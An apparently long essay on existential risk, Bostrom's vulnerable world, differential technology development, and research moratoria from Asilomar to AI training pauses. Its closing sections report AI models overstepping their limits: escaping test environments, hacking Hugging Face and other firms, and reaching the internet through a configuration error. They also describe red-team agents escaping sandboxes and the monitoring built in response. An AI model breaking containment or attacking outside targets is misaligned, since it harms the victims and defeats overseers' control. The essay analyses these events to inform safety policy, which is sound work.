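| Easy nukes (type 1) | Mass destruction becomes so easy that the few people who want it can cause it | The bomb made of glass, metal and a battery |
| Safe first strike (type 2a) | A few powerful states gain by using their most destructive weapons | Submarines become easy to find, so whichever side attacks first can disarm the other |
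| Worse global warming (type 2b) | Very many people each gain by doing a little damage, which adds up | The climate is several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than it really is |
| Surprising strangelets (type 0) | People go ahead with a technology after ordinary scrutiny, but it has a hidden danger | A physics experiment turns the Earth into strange matter |

The remedies differ too. When two superpowers are tempted to strike first, a more peaceful government in one of them could make a large difference, but when anyone can build a devastating weapon, reducing the number of people who want to use it helps little. Bostrom estimates that halving their number would lower the risk by only about 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilization. If the number needed is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range of six powers of ten, halving the number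 of attackers matters only within a band of 0.3 powers of ten, which is 5% of the range.

### What Bostrom does and does not recommend

Bostrom considers four ways of making a vulnerable world safe: restricting technology, changing human motives, preventing crimes before they happen and governing the world more effectively. He rejects a general halt to invention as unrealistic, and so harmful that it would amount to an existential catastrophe. He thinks changing motives would give only partial protection. He concludes that a *general* ability to survive black balls would require extremely effective preventive policing within countries and strong governance between them.

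He illustrates the policing with a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, AI systems analyse the recordings in real time, and officers intervene if somebody seems to be preparing mass destruction. He estimates that monitoring everyone would take less than 1% of world output if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year.

Bostrom gives no overall verdict on whether anyone should build this system, though some readers have taken it as a proposal. He chose the Orwellian name as a reminder of what such a system might do. He claims only that the possibility of black balls is one reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that his hypothesis is true. He suggests starting with much more modest steps, including background checks in some laboratories, better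 monitoring of disease outbreaks, and leaving DNA synthesis to a few closely supervised companies.

But he does not think people can safely wait for a black ball to appear before they consider surveillance. A laboratory might publish a result one week, and the next week a blogger might explain how anyone could use it to kill millions. A surveillance system that takes years to build would then come too late. So he discusses building one in advance and leaving it mostly unused, while admitting that this would create the means for "turnkey totalitarianism".

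### A friendly world

Nielsen calls the contrasting view the friendly world hypothesis. On this view, people are extremely unlikely ever to gain capabilities that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even if policing and global governance remain as weak as they are now. He describes it as only a rough converse of Bostrom's hypothesis. Both hypotheses would be true if some future invention were almost certain to kill a fifth of humanity but nothing could end civilization.

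For most of his life, Nielsen assumed the world was friendly, and thought society should pursue basic science aggressively and ban only obviously harmful applications, such as leaded petrol. He now has doubts. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), he says that under present institutions people will probably one day discover a "recipe for ruin", a simple, cheap set of instructions that a small group could use to do catastrophic damage to humanity.

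To show how hard such a recipe might be to notice, Nielsen imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and deserts of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Carbon dioxide puts out ordinary fires, so the inhabitants have hardly ever seen one. But magnesium burns hot enough to take oxygen from carbon dioxide. Once the inhabitants knew enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and an intense spark, one of them could set the deserts alight. Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations, but his example shows that a planet can seem safe for thousands of years only because nobody on it understands chemistry.

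He also answers the argument that if such a disaster were easy to cause, it would already have happened by accident. The argument works for particle collisions, which cosmic rays cause all the time, but not for complicated arrangements of matter. Only a tiny fraction of those have occurred naturally, and somebody who understands the subject can work out where to look for a dangerous one.

Neither hypothesis is easy to test. A catastrophe could refute the belief in a friendly world, but that would be worse than remaining uncertain. People can still criticize specific claims about a particular virus or weapon. The urn metaphor does not give a fallibilist a specific account of how something could disable error correction, since it applies equally to a new battery and a new pathogen. It is therefore a reason to look for dangers and prepare for surprises, but not to stop a particular project.

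### Can later inventions make earlier ones safe?

One reply to Bostrom is that the draws from his urn are not independent. A lethal virus is much less dangerous to people who have a good vaccine, and fire is less dangerous in a city with fire engines and brick walls. So whether a ball is black depends partly on what people have already drawn. Bostrom agrees that the simple urn is unrealistic and says some balls might be tied together or have a texture that hints at their colour.

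There is good evidence that the order of inventions matters. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, points out that little prevented people from inventing vaccines before they began long ocean voyages. Chinese doctors were inoculating patients against smallpox by 1549. He argues that if Europeans had had vaccines before they crossed the Atlantic, they could have prevented the pandemics that devastated the Americas. But this also shows that the safe order does not come about by itself, because people made the voyages first.

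Some of Bostrom's critics conclude that people should make discoveries as fast as possible, so that the remedy for each danger arrives sooner. They may be right about dangers that grow slowly. But discovering a remedy is much quicker than distributing it. An attacker has to release a virus only once, while a vaccine has to reach billions of people. In 2020 scientists needed only days to design a Covid-19 vaccine, so designing it faster would have saved almost no time.

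Deutsch's side also hopes that defence will outpace attack in general. People have a good record against natural dangers and accidents. They eradicated smallpox, and large fires destroy modern cities much less often than they did wooden ones. But an attacker, unlike a fire, looks for the weakest point. Eighty years after the first nuclear weapons, no country has a reliable defence against a large nuclear attack, and governments rely on the threat of retaliation instead. Bostrom cites one estimate that the superpowers had less than an even chance of avoiding nuclear war, though other scholars think the danger was always small.

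Defenders have one large advantage because far more people want to preserve civilization than to destroy it. They can usually win if attackers need many skilled helpers and expensive equipment, but the advantage disappears if one person with cheap equipment is enough. Nielsen worries most about dangers that would be extremely hard to defend against no matter what else people had invented, such as an easily made machine that copies itself using materials from its surroundings. Nobody knows whether such a thing is possible, so we can hope that defence will always win but can't be sure of it.

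### Surveillance and the correction of errors

Critics also object that the surveillance Bostrom proposes might do more harm than the dangers it is meant to prevent. A government that can detect every plot could use the same surveillance to detect every opposition meeting. If that government made a mistake, or a tyrant took control of it, people might be unable to organize against it, and the surveillance would itself be a disabling error.

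Bostrom similarly warns that if a world government fell under the influence of a pernicious ideology, it might never allow anyone to try the alternatives that would reveal a better way.

Governments have often misused surveillance. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 90,000 employees and well over 150,000 informants, and used them against critics of the government. The regime collapsed in 1989, but that is weak evidence that people could correct a society under worldwide surveillance. East Germans had a free country next door, which nobody would have under a worldwide system, and the Soviet Union declined to send troops to save East Germany's rulers.

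Nielsen asks whether surveillance could, with very strong guarantees, detect catastrophic plots while protecting ordinary liberties. He finds it encouraging that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi knew about most East Germans, yet seems to have done relatively little harm. Bostrom suggests requiring several independent groups to agree before anyone can use the system. Such safeguards are worth studying, but they remain unproven. Courts, competitors and a free press constrain Apple, and the fear is that an all-seeing government would weaken those constraints.

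The objection applies fully only to surveillance of everyone. A rule requiring companies to check who orders the DNA of dangerous viruses gives a government very little power over its critics, and a later government could repeal it. A follower of Popper can therefore support this rule while opposing the freedom tag.

### Risk per year and risk per step

Whether speed protects people depends on the kind of risk they face. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks. A state risk lasts as long as people remain in a dangerous situation, as a world without a defence against asteroids does until it builds one. A step risk comes from making a change, such as switching on the first machine of a new kind, and ends once people have made the change safely. Moving faster reduces a state risk but may not reduce a step risk, just as running twice as fast across a minefield,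 in Bostrom's example, does not halve the danger.

Let *h* be the risk per year, *T* the number of years people spend in the dangerous state and *s* the hazard of the step that takes them out of it. Their chance of survival is about e^−(*hT* + *s*). If the risk is 0.1% a year for 200 years and the step hazard is 0.1, then *hT* + *s* = 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, and the chance of survival is about 74%.

If people progress twice as fast, they spend only 100 years in danger, so the total hazard falls to 0.2 and their chance of survival rises to about 82%. But if hurrying also makes them twice as likely to get the step wrong, the total hazard is 0.3 (0.1 from the years in danger and 0.2 from the step), and their chance of survival is 74% again.

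| Speed of progress | Survival if haste does not affect the step | Survival if the step hazard rises in proportion to speed |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 61% | 64% |
| Normal | 74% | 74% |
| Double | 82% | 74% |
| Four times | 86% | 64% |

In the middle column, going faster always improves the chance of survival, but the remaining step hazard keeps that chance from exceeding 90%. In the right-hand column, the chance of survival peaks at only 75%, at about 1.4 times normal speed. So the case for speed depends heavily on whether people become more careless as they hurry.

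The case for faster progress also depends on how dangerous it is to stay at the current stage. At Ord's figure for natural risks, 1 in 10,000 per century, the hazard over 200 years is 0.0002, and doubling the speed of progress would remove half of it. If haste raised the hazard of the step forward from 0.1 to 0.1001, it would cancel that benefit. Asteroids and supervolcanoes are therefore a weak reason to hurry. Nuclear weapons are a much better one, if there is reason to think that further progress would make nuclear war less likely.

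The balance changes if the aim is to save the people now alive rather than to preserve civilization. In a note to his 2019 paper, Bostrom says someone who cares a great deal about people now alive may see the present world as "bleeding", because people are constantly dying of causes, such as ageing, that better technology might prevent. On that view, every year of delay does large and fairly certain harm.

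### Two growth models

In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), the economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner try to work out what these considerations imply together. They assume that the yearly risk of catastrophe depends on how advanced technology is and how much people give up to make it safer. Better technology makes people richer but may also make the world more dangerous.

They conclude that faster growth usually lowers the chance that a catastrophe will ever happen, even if it raises the yearly risk at first. One reason is that people spend less time at each level of technology. Let *A* be the level, δ(*A*) the yearly risk at that level and *v* the speed at which *A* rises. The total hazard on the way from one level to another is ∫ δ(*A*)/*v* d*A*. Doubling *v* halves this total, however dangerous the later levels are.

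The other reason is that richer people will pay more for safety. An extra £1,000 means less to them than to a poor person, and they have more to lose by dying. So under good policy the yearly risk can rise for a while and then fall, as some kinds of pollution have done in countries that grew rich. Faster growth makes the safer period start sooner.

This is the best formal support for Deutsch's view, but it rests on demanding assumptions. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider an acceleration of technology as a whole, so their result does not apply if people speed up a dangerous technology but not the means of controlling it. They also accept that acceleration can increase the risk if policy is bad enough, or if the acceleration is dangerous in itself. Both exceptions are realistic. Governments will tend to do too little because a country that pays for the world's safety gets only part of the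 benefit, as the countries that first banned spray cans discovered. A step risk also does not shrink when *v* rises.

The Stanford economist Charles Jones reached a more cautious result about AI in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his simplest model, AI makes people's consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Society decides how many years to use AI before stopping, which ends both the growth and the risk.

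The answer depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. Jones first assumes that each 10% rise in consumption is worth the same however rich people are, and that a year of life is initially worth six times a year's consumption. In these units, another year of AI brings a gain of 0.1, and the expected loss is 1% of the value of life, which is initially 0.06. As people get richer, the value of life rises by 0.1 a year. After 40 years it reaches 10, and the expected loss equals the gain. By then people consume about 55 times as much as at the start, and they have run a 33% risk of extinction.

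Few people would accept that gamble, and small changes in the assumptions change the recommendation. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the expected loss in the first year is 0.12, so society should never start. If people value further riches somewhat less than in the first version, they should stop after about four and a half years, having run a total risk of about 4%.

Jones also finds that a much larger risk can be worth taking if AI helps people live longer. For example, people who expect to live 100 more years might be offered a treatment that will either kill them all or give them 200. If they care only about their own expected years of life, they should accept any risk of death below 50%. People who also care about future generations would accept a much smaller risk, because the treatment endangers those generations, who would live longer anyway if people found a safer way to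 develop it later.

The two papers differ mainly in what they attribute the danger to. Trammell and Aschenbrenner attribute it to a stage that society has to pass through, so it makes sense to get through it quickly. In Jones's simplest model, the danger lasts as long as people use one technology, and they are free to stop using it. Neither paper provides a way to determine which description fits a particular machine.

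### Choosing what to speed up

People can also try to delay dangerous technologies, especially those that increase existential risk, and hasten those that protect against dangers from nature or other technologies. Bostrom recommends this approach and calls it differential technological development. Sandberg traces the idea to the Mohists, a Chinese school of the Warring States period, who spread knowledge of how to defend cities to make aggressive war impractical.

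Bostrom argues that the timing of an invention matters, in reply to the common objection that holding back a useful technology is pointless because somebody will invent it eventually. If a dangerous technology creates a risk every month until people have a defence, delaying it by one month has some value. He adds that a scientist whose work makes no difference to when a discovery happens is wasting her time, and should stop for that reason.

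Sandberg would rather speed up protective technologies than delay harmful ones, because no ban he examined was completely effective. Bans worked best when the technology needed large, visible equipment or when few people wanted it, as with human cloning. The American government failed to control the spread of encryption in the 1990s because anyone could copy the code. The weapon in Bostrom's thought experiment would be as easy to copy as software.

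This approach lies between Deutsch's and a general slowdown. Its supporters agree with Deutsch that people need new knowledge to be safe, but think people can sometimes tell which knowledge they need most. This is plausible for near-term decisions. Hardly anyone would dispute that fireproof building materials and safer aircraft protect people.

Nielsen doubts that people can sort technologies so neatly over the long term. A missile shield seems defensive, but it may make a country more willing to attack first. Bostrom lists some kinds of geoengineering among the technologies to avoid, while others see geoengineering as protection against climate change. In 2002 Bostrom suggested that developing superintelligence early would be desirable because it could reduce the dangers of nanotechnology, but few people who favour differential development would now class superintelligence as a defensive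 technology.

Nielsen argues that markets supply too little safety, because much of the benefit goes to people who have not paid for it. A firm that sells air filters earns money from its customers, but nothing from strangers who avoid infection because those customers stayed healthy. Governments could subsidize such products or tax technologies that endanger others, and Nielsen suggests considering an "AI danger tax" similar to a carbon tax. Governments would then have to estimate future harms and resist companies that want their own products counted as defences.

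### d/acc and Crawford's reservations

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed his own version in a 2023 essay, *My techno-optimism*. He called it d/acc, short for defensive acceleration, though the *d* can also stand for decentralized, democratic or differential. He wants people to build technologies that make defense easier than attack, such as better ventilation against airborne disease, early warning of outbreaks and more secure software.

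Buterin emphasizes decentralization in direct response to the kind of remedy Bostrom describes. If ordinary people can defend themselves, they have less need of a powerful government to protect them. A filter that removes viruses from the air works against diseases nobody has thought of yet, does not require anyone to watch the people in the room, and is easy to remove if it turns out to be a mistake. It therefore meets both Deutsch's demand for protection against the unforeseen and Popper's demand for reforms that can be corrected. But filters would not stop a nuclear missile, and for dangers that nobody can defend against, d/acc leaves people with the same choice as before.

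Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of progress, thinks differential development is broadly right but objects to one reason people give for it. Ord suggested speeding up protective technologies because preventing the risky ones may be too difficult. Crawford replies that most risky technologies are also extremely valuable, so people should want to have them safely rather than regret that they cannot stop them. Like Deutsch, he considers it a fundamental error to slow all progress for the sake of safety.

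However, he does not think progress automatically makes people safer. He argues that technology creates safety when people make safety a goal, and probably creates risk by default when they are pursuing something else, such as speed or power. He admits that people have usually waited for deaths before fixing the cause, and that this will not work for existential risks.

Crawford's examples also show how hard it is to choose the right defences in advance. When X-rays were new, people worried that men would use them to see through women's clothes, and overlooked burns and cancer. Alexander Fleming correctly warned that bacteria would become resistant to antibiotics, but doctors overprescribed them for decades anyway. A government that decides which technologies are defensive will also overlook some dangers and ignore correct warnings about others. Nielsen therefore recommends that people with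 different backgrounds assess each technology independently and repeat the assessment as they learn more.

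## Reversible steps and deliberate pauses

Nielsen's advice to reassess technologies as people learn more is useful only if they can still act on the new assessment. Anyone who expects to find mistakes in her present beliefs therefore has a reason to give up some benefits to keep her choices reversible. So fallibilism itself provides a case for some precaution.

### The value of keeping a choice open

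Two economics papers from 1974 put the case into mathematics. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area when nobody yet knows how much people will come to value it undeveloped. Claude Henry studied the same kind of decision in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*. A government that preserves a valley this year can still flood it next year, but flooding it is permanent. A planner who assumes he will learn nothing later will flood too many valleys, because he leaves out the value of deciding later with better information, which economists call option value. Even a planner who is indifferent to risk should count it.

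Suppose a project yields 10 now and can't be stopped once it has started. It has a 0.8 chance of being sound, in which case it later yields another 100, and a 0.2 chance of being faulty, in which case it later loses 300. People could start at once, wait, or run a pilot at one-twentieth of full scale, which would reveal whether the project is sound, and start the full project only if it is.

| Policy | Calculation | Expected value |
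|---|---|---|
| Go ahead now | 10 + 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 | 30 |
| Wait until the truth is known | 0.8 × 100 | 80 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then go ahead | 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 | 20 |
| Pilot, if its harm shrinks with its scale | 0.5 + 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 15 | 77.5 |
| Pilot, if its harm does not shrink | 0.5 + 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 | 20.5 |

Waiting is worthwhile only if people learn from it. If they learn nothing, they lose the first 10. In this example, waiting is better than going ahead only if they have more than a one in six chance of discovering the truth. They also need to discover it fairly soon. If the project yielded 10 in every year of the wait, a six-year wait would be worth the same as going ahead.

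A pilot is worth running only if any harm it causes stays small. If a new crop fails in one field, the damage is limited to that field, but a virus that escapes from a small laboratory can spread as far as one from a large laboratory. A pilot laboratory is therefore worth less than going ahead at full scale immediately, because it carries the full risk for a twentieth of the early income.

Waiting does slightly better than the pilot in the table, but only on the assumption that we will learn the truth without a trial. Often nobody finds out whether something works until somebody tries it, as Deutsch would insist, and in those cases the best cautious policy is a small trial.

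Deutsch would also object to the probabilities, but the comparison does not need precise ones. Waiting until the truth is known is better than going ahead whenever the chance of a fault is more than 1 in 30. A more serious difficulty is that waiting does little harm in the example, but does much more if patients die in the meantime.

### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus into a species of bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus could cause tumours in hamsters. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, asked him what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and Berg put the experiment off.

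In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking biologists everywhere to do the same. They wanted to defer experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins, and experiments that would join the DNA of animal viruses to DNA that multiplies in bacteria. They also asked biologists to think carefully before putting other animal DNA into bacteria, but proposed no limits on other research. The letter had no legal force, but as far as anyone knows, biologists complied.

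About 140 people, most of them biologists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. They agreed that most of the experiments could go ahead if the containment matched the estimated danger, and that a few should still wait. Sydney Brenner, a British biologist, argued for using weakened bacteria. The meeting's recommendations replaced the voluntary pause, and in June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued the containment rules that Morone and Woodhouse later praised.

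During the pause, biologists worked out how to safely do the experiments that would measure the danger. They learned little about its size, because nobody was doing those experiments yet, and the reassuring tests came later. So the pause was valuable mainly because it turned a trial that might have done unlimited harm into one whose harm would stay small.

James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, signed the letter but later called the moratorium a mistake, because the fears had proved groundless. He was judging the decision by evidence that nobody had in 1974. A better criticism is that pausing was unusually easy in this case, because few laboratories could splice genes, most of them depended on government grants, and no company was yet selling the results.

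### Gain-of-function research, 2014 to 2017

Gain-of-function experiments give a virus new abilities, such as spreading more easily. In 2011 a Dutch team and an American one each reported a bird flu virus that could pass through the air between ferrets. In January 2012 influenza researchers agreed to pause such work for 60 days while people discussed it, and the pause lasted a year.

In 2014 staff at American government laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu, and found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. On 17 October that year the White House announced a pause in new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals, and asked researchers who already had funding to stop voluntarily. The pause at first applied to 21 projects, and the NIH later let about half of them resume.

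The government commissioned a study of more than 1,000 pages on the risks and benefits of gain-of-function research. The government's advisory board then concluded that only a small part of this research raised serious new dangers, which meant officials could write narrower rules. But the consultants who did the study found very little data on how often laboratory workers make mistakes, so they could not confidently estimate the likelihood of an accident.

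The pause ended on 19 December 2017. Under the new rules, a government panel had to review any proposed research likely to create a more dangerous pandemic virus before the NIH could fund it. Critics complained that the panel met in secret and reviewed only a handful of proposals. In May 2025 President Trump ordered another pause.

Biologists had a plan for restarting about seven months into their 1974 pause. The later pause lasted more than three years, and the most important number remained unknown when it ended. It may still have been worthwhile, since a single escaped pandemic virus could kill millions, but it was a poor way to learn. The government could have spent some of that time collecting the missing records of laboratory accidents.

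### Deutsch's concession

In his 2023 dialogue with Pinker and Deutsch, Walker asked whether they could name any technology that it would be reasonable to stop or slow the development of. Pinker suggested gain-of-function research. Deutsch first distinguished halting research from keeping it secret, as the Americans did with the atomic bomb. He had no example of his own, but he agreed that "under some circumstances, there would be an argument for a moratorium" on gain-of-function research.

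Deutsch's general argument for going ahead applies to virus research as much as to anything else. If he allows that a moratorium on that research might be justified, he concedes that a specific danger can outweigh unknown benefits.

He immediately raised the objection that not everyone obeys a moratorium, and that bad actors "are definitely not going to obey it" if breaking it would give them a military advantage. History supports him. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons, then secretly built a huge programme to make them. While Western biologists were discussing the safety of gene splicing at Asilomar, Soviet officials were planning to use it in weapons.

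The objection is much weaker when the danger is an accident. Suppose eight laboratories do risky experiments, and each laboratory has a 0.1% chance per year of releasing a deadly virus. If five of them stop, the total risk falls from about 0.8% to about 0.3% a year. Each laboratory that stops makes everyone safer, even if others continue. Those who stop developing a weapon, by contrast, may make themselves easier to attack. The American funding pause dealt mainly with accidents, so it did not need the cooperation of hostile governments.

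Pinker raised the possibility that a society may not need to ban a weapon that takes an enormous deliberate effort to build, because it can decline to make the effort. He wondered whether anyone would have built the atomic bomb without the war against the Nazis. Deutsch thought that somebody would have done so by 2023, and that the result would have been more dangerous if the West had no bombs of its own. He argued that declining to build a weapon delays others only by a finite amount, while their cost of building it falls over time. He is probably right, but a finite delay can still be enough if people use it to prepare.

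### Iterative deployment

AI developers have had their own reason for preferring small steps to long waits. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, argued that the company should release a series of gradually more powerful systems, so that people could get used to them and developers could learn how people use and misuse them. OpenAI calls this iterative deployment, and it closely resembles Popper's piecemeal engineering.

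The company had done something similar in 2019 with GPT-2, a program that writes text. It released four versions between February and November, the largest more than ten times the size of the smallest, and looked for signs of misuse between releases. It found no strong evidence of misuse and published the full model.

Altman also thought that a long wait might make later progress more abrupt. If developers stop training for a year while factories go on making chips, they can restart with many more chips and make a bigger jump. People would have less chance to learn from the steps in between. This is one of the better objections to a moratorium, but it applies mainly to a pause that stops all training and then ends suddenly. It is weaker if developers continue with small experiments or limit how fast they move afterwards.

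But a release can be a large step. ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million users within about two months, much faster than the food preservative in the earlier example spread. OpenAI can still change or withdraw ChatGPT because it runs the program on its own computers, but nobody can recall a model once its developer has published it for anyone to copy.

Iterative deployment also assumes that the main danger comes from what the public does with a system, so developers can safely test it in private first. The events of 2026 cast doubt on this assumption.

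### The incidents and pauses of 2026

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke out of a controlled environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models and data, along with four other services. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) did not name the four. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Hugging Face had detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced that its AI was responsible.

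Other companies had similar incidents. KTVU lists one at Meta and one at Anthropic, whose staff reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that its model Claude had hacked three organisations. In September Google reported that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during a test in May. Google disclosed the attacks only after the *Wall Street Journal* had asked about them.

OpenAI described its response in August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It slowed down because of the July incident and early evidence that Astra, a model it was still developing, might be capable of extremely serious cyberattacks. Immediately after the incident, it stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then checked the affected projects one at a time before letting them restart.

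The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and software rewards it for success. The largest planned run stayed on hold for longer while researchers used smaller runs to check the models' behavior and the safeguards. OpenAI's later post *Path to Astra* (2026) dates that run's restart to 28 August. Many other projects involving Astra had to wait until they met the new security rules.

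Those rules required stronger isolation for any program that runs code written by a model, and more barriers between research computers and the internet. OpenAI also extended its monitoring, which had concentrated on the work it thought riskiest and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. Under the new system, software inspects a model's internal activity continuously and passes anything suspicious to automated investigators. For the most serious alarms, staff are supposed to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

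Like the Wingspread statement, this puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, but only after a specific warning and for a single activity. The monitoring also takes substantial computing power, which OpenAI estimates at about 20% of that used by the work it monitors. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, its main document on security.

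Anthropic took smaller steps that summer. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it reported halting outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and pausing its riskier reinforcement learning tasks for several weeks.

In September one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI contained the incident and again stopped training its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the pause ended on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. Some of them got out of their restricted environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses, improved its ability to monitor and shut down models, and resumed training.

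The exercise also helped people outside the company. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the agents found a flaw in Brotli, a program that many websites use to compress data, that could have let an attacker run code on other people's computers. Brotli's developers had removed the cause from their source code in February without realising it was dangerous, but had not yet released a new version. A pause can therefore produce the kind of unexpected discovery that Deutsch attributes to going ahead.

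Three days before the restart, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. Ideally, they would write a "safety case", a structured, evidence-based argument of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. The company admits that rigorous safety cases are hard to make for AI, because each new level of ability can bring new behaviour, and describes them as a goal to work towards. The agents' escape attempts gave OpenAI useful evidence before the restart, but it did not claim to meet that ideal.

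### Why slow down now?

Companies that pause voluntarily have to worry about rivals that do not. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic withdrew its promise as competition increased, which is a reason to be wary of relying on such promises.

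Seven months later its chief executive called for everyone to slow down, though not to halt training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) links his proposal to an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. He gives two reasons for the change. AI has begun to speed up the development of AI, and the models in the Hugging Face incident attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He proposes that each leading company let outside evaluators work inside it with the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that their governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

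Amodei thinks an earlier proposal for a pause made little sense. In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about risks from technology, asked developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but no leading company did. He objects that nobody could answer the question "what would you do with the extra time?" The models of 2023 were too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own, so studying them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By contrast, the models of 2026 misbehave in ways that researchers can study.

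This is the right question to ask of any pause, and Amodei's answer is convincing for research on misbehaviour but less so for everything else he now recommends. Companies could have isolated their research computers, recorded what their models were doing and let outside evaluators in before they had a model that could hack. If they had used even part of 2023 for that work, some of the escapes in 2026 might have failed.

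NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* summarises four uses Amodei lists for the time he hopes to gain now. Companies would fix weaknesses in how they train and monitor models, work on keeping more capable models safe, study what happens inside models, and improve their tests, since powerful models may evade the present ones. Amodei prefers checkpoints to an indefinite pause. When a model reached a certain level of ability, its developer would have to show specific evidence of safety before going further. Moratoria often lack an agreed condition for ending, and checkpoints of this kind avoid that problem.

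### The delay of November 2026

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic was itself slowing down and had postponed pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities from a very large body of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying the delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei calls this very substantial, because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He adds that no incident prompted it.

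Anthropic is using the pause to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what people intend. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from improving the models' abilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 others are following. Smaller experiments continue, and Amodei expects them to make up for some of the delay. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) adds that the company has found and fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems. If Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress by January, it will wait longer.

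The company also adopted an experimental rule that, after training a model that advances the state of the art, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research to make later models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, describes this as a first step towards a speed limit. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, according to UNN, which attributes the difference to commercial pressure. If the company finished such a model every 120 days, a 14-day wait would cover about 12% of the interval, and a 90-day wait would cover 75%. Researchers could keep using the previous model in the meantime, so even a 90-day wait would slow them by less than 75%.

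In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. The first is Deutsch's objection to moratoria. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that America's lead over China is large enough to make this worry manageable. He also asks whether Amodei would support a pause that every country joined, and why Amodei is confident that his company would notice if it could not build AI safely. The question about a universal pause matters because, if bad actors were the only problem, a pause that everyone could verify would solve it, and the case against pausing would have to rest on the lost benefits.

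OpenAI wants to address the problem of rivals by making progress easier to measure. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed on the same day that developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models pass each of a series of thresholds. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) explains that they would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Altman and Brockman complain that OpenAI has to make major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow similar standards, and say that its September pause had a "real competitive cost". OpenAI has decided to publish its own perplexity figures over time, but this will help only if others do the same and somebody can check the figures.

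Altman had already accepted in September that a greater focus on safety would be costly. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that he thought this focus was worthwhile in order to maintain confidence that American companies are developing AI responsibly.

### Correction, but late

These pauses arguably show error correction working. Companies discovered that their models had done things nobody wanted, stopped the activities most likely to make it happen again, looked for the causes and restarted with better safeguards. OpenAI also reviewed its models' past activity and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions. Its September incident seems to have been much less serious than the one in July. The pauses were short and let other research continue, so they avoided much of the harm that Deutsch expects from precaution.

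The case that correction came late is at least as strong. Hugging Face noticed the July attack before OpenAI had told anyone about it. OpenAI could have found the gaps in its monitoring without an attack, just by asking which runs it was not watching. Google's models had broken into other companies four months before the public heard about it. A model still got onto the internet in September, after OpenAI's August overhaul, and the agents that then tested the defences found more ways out.

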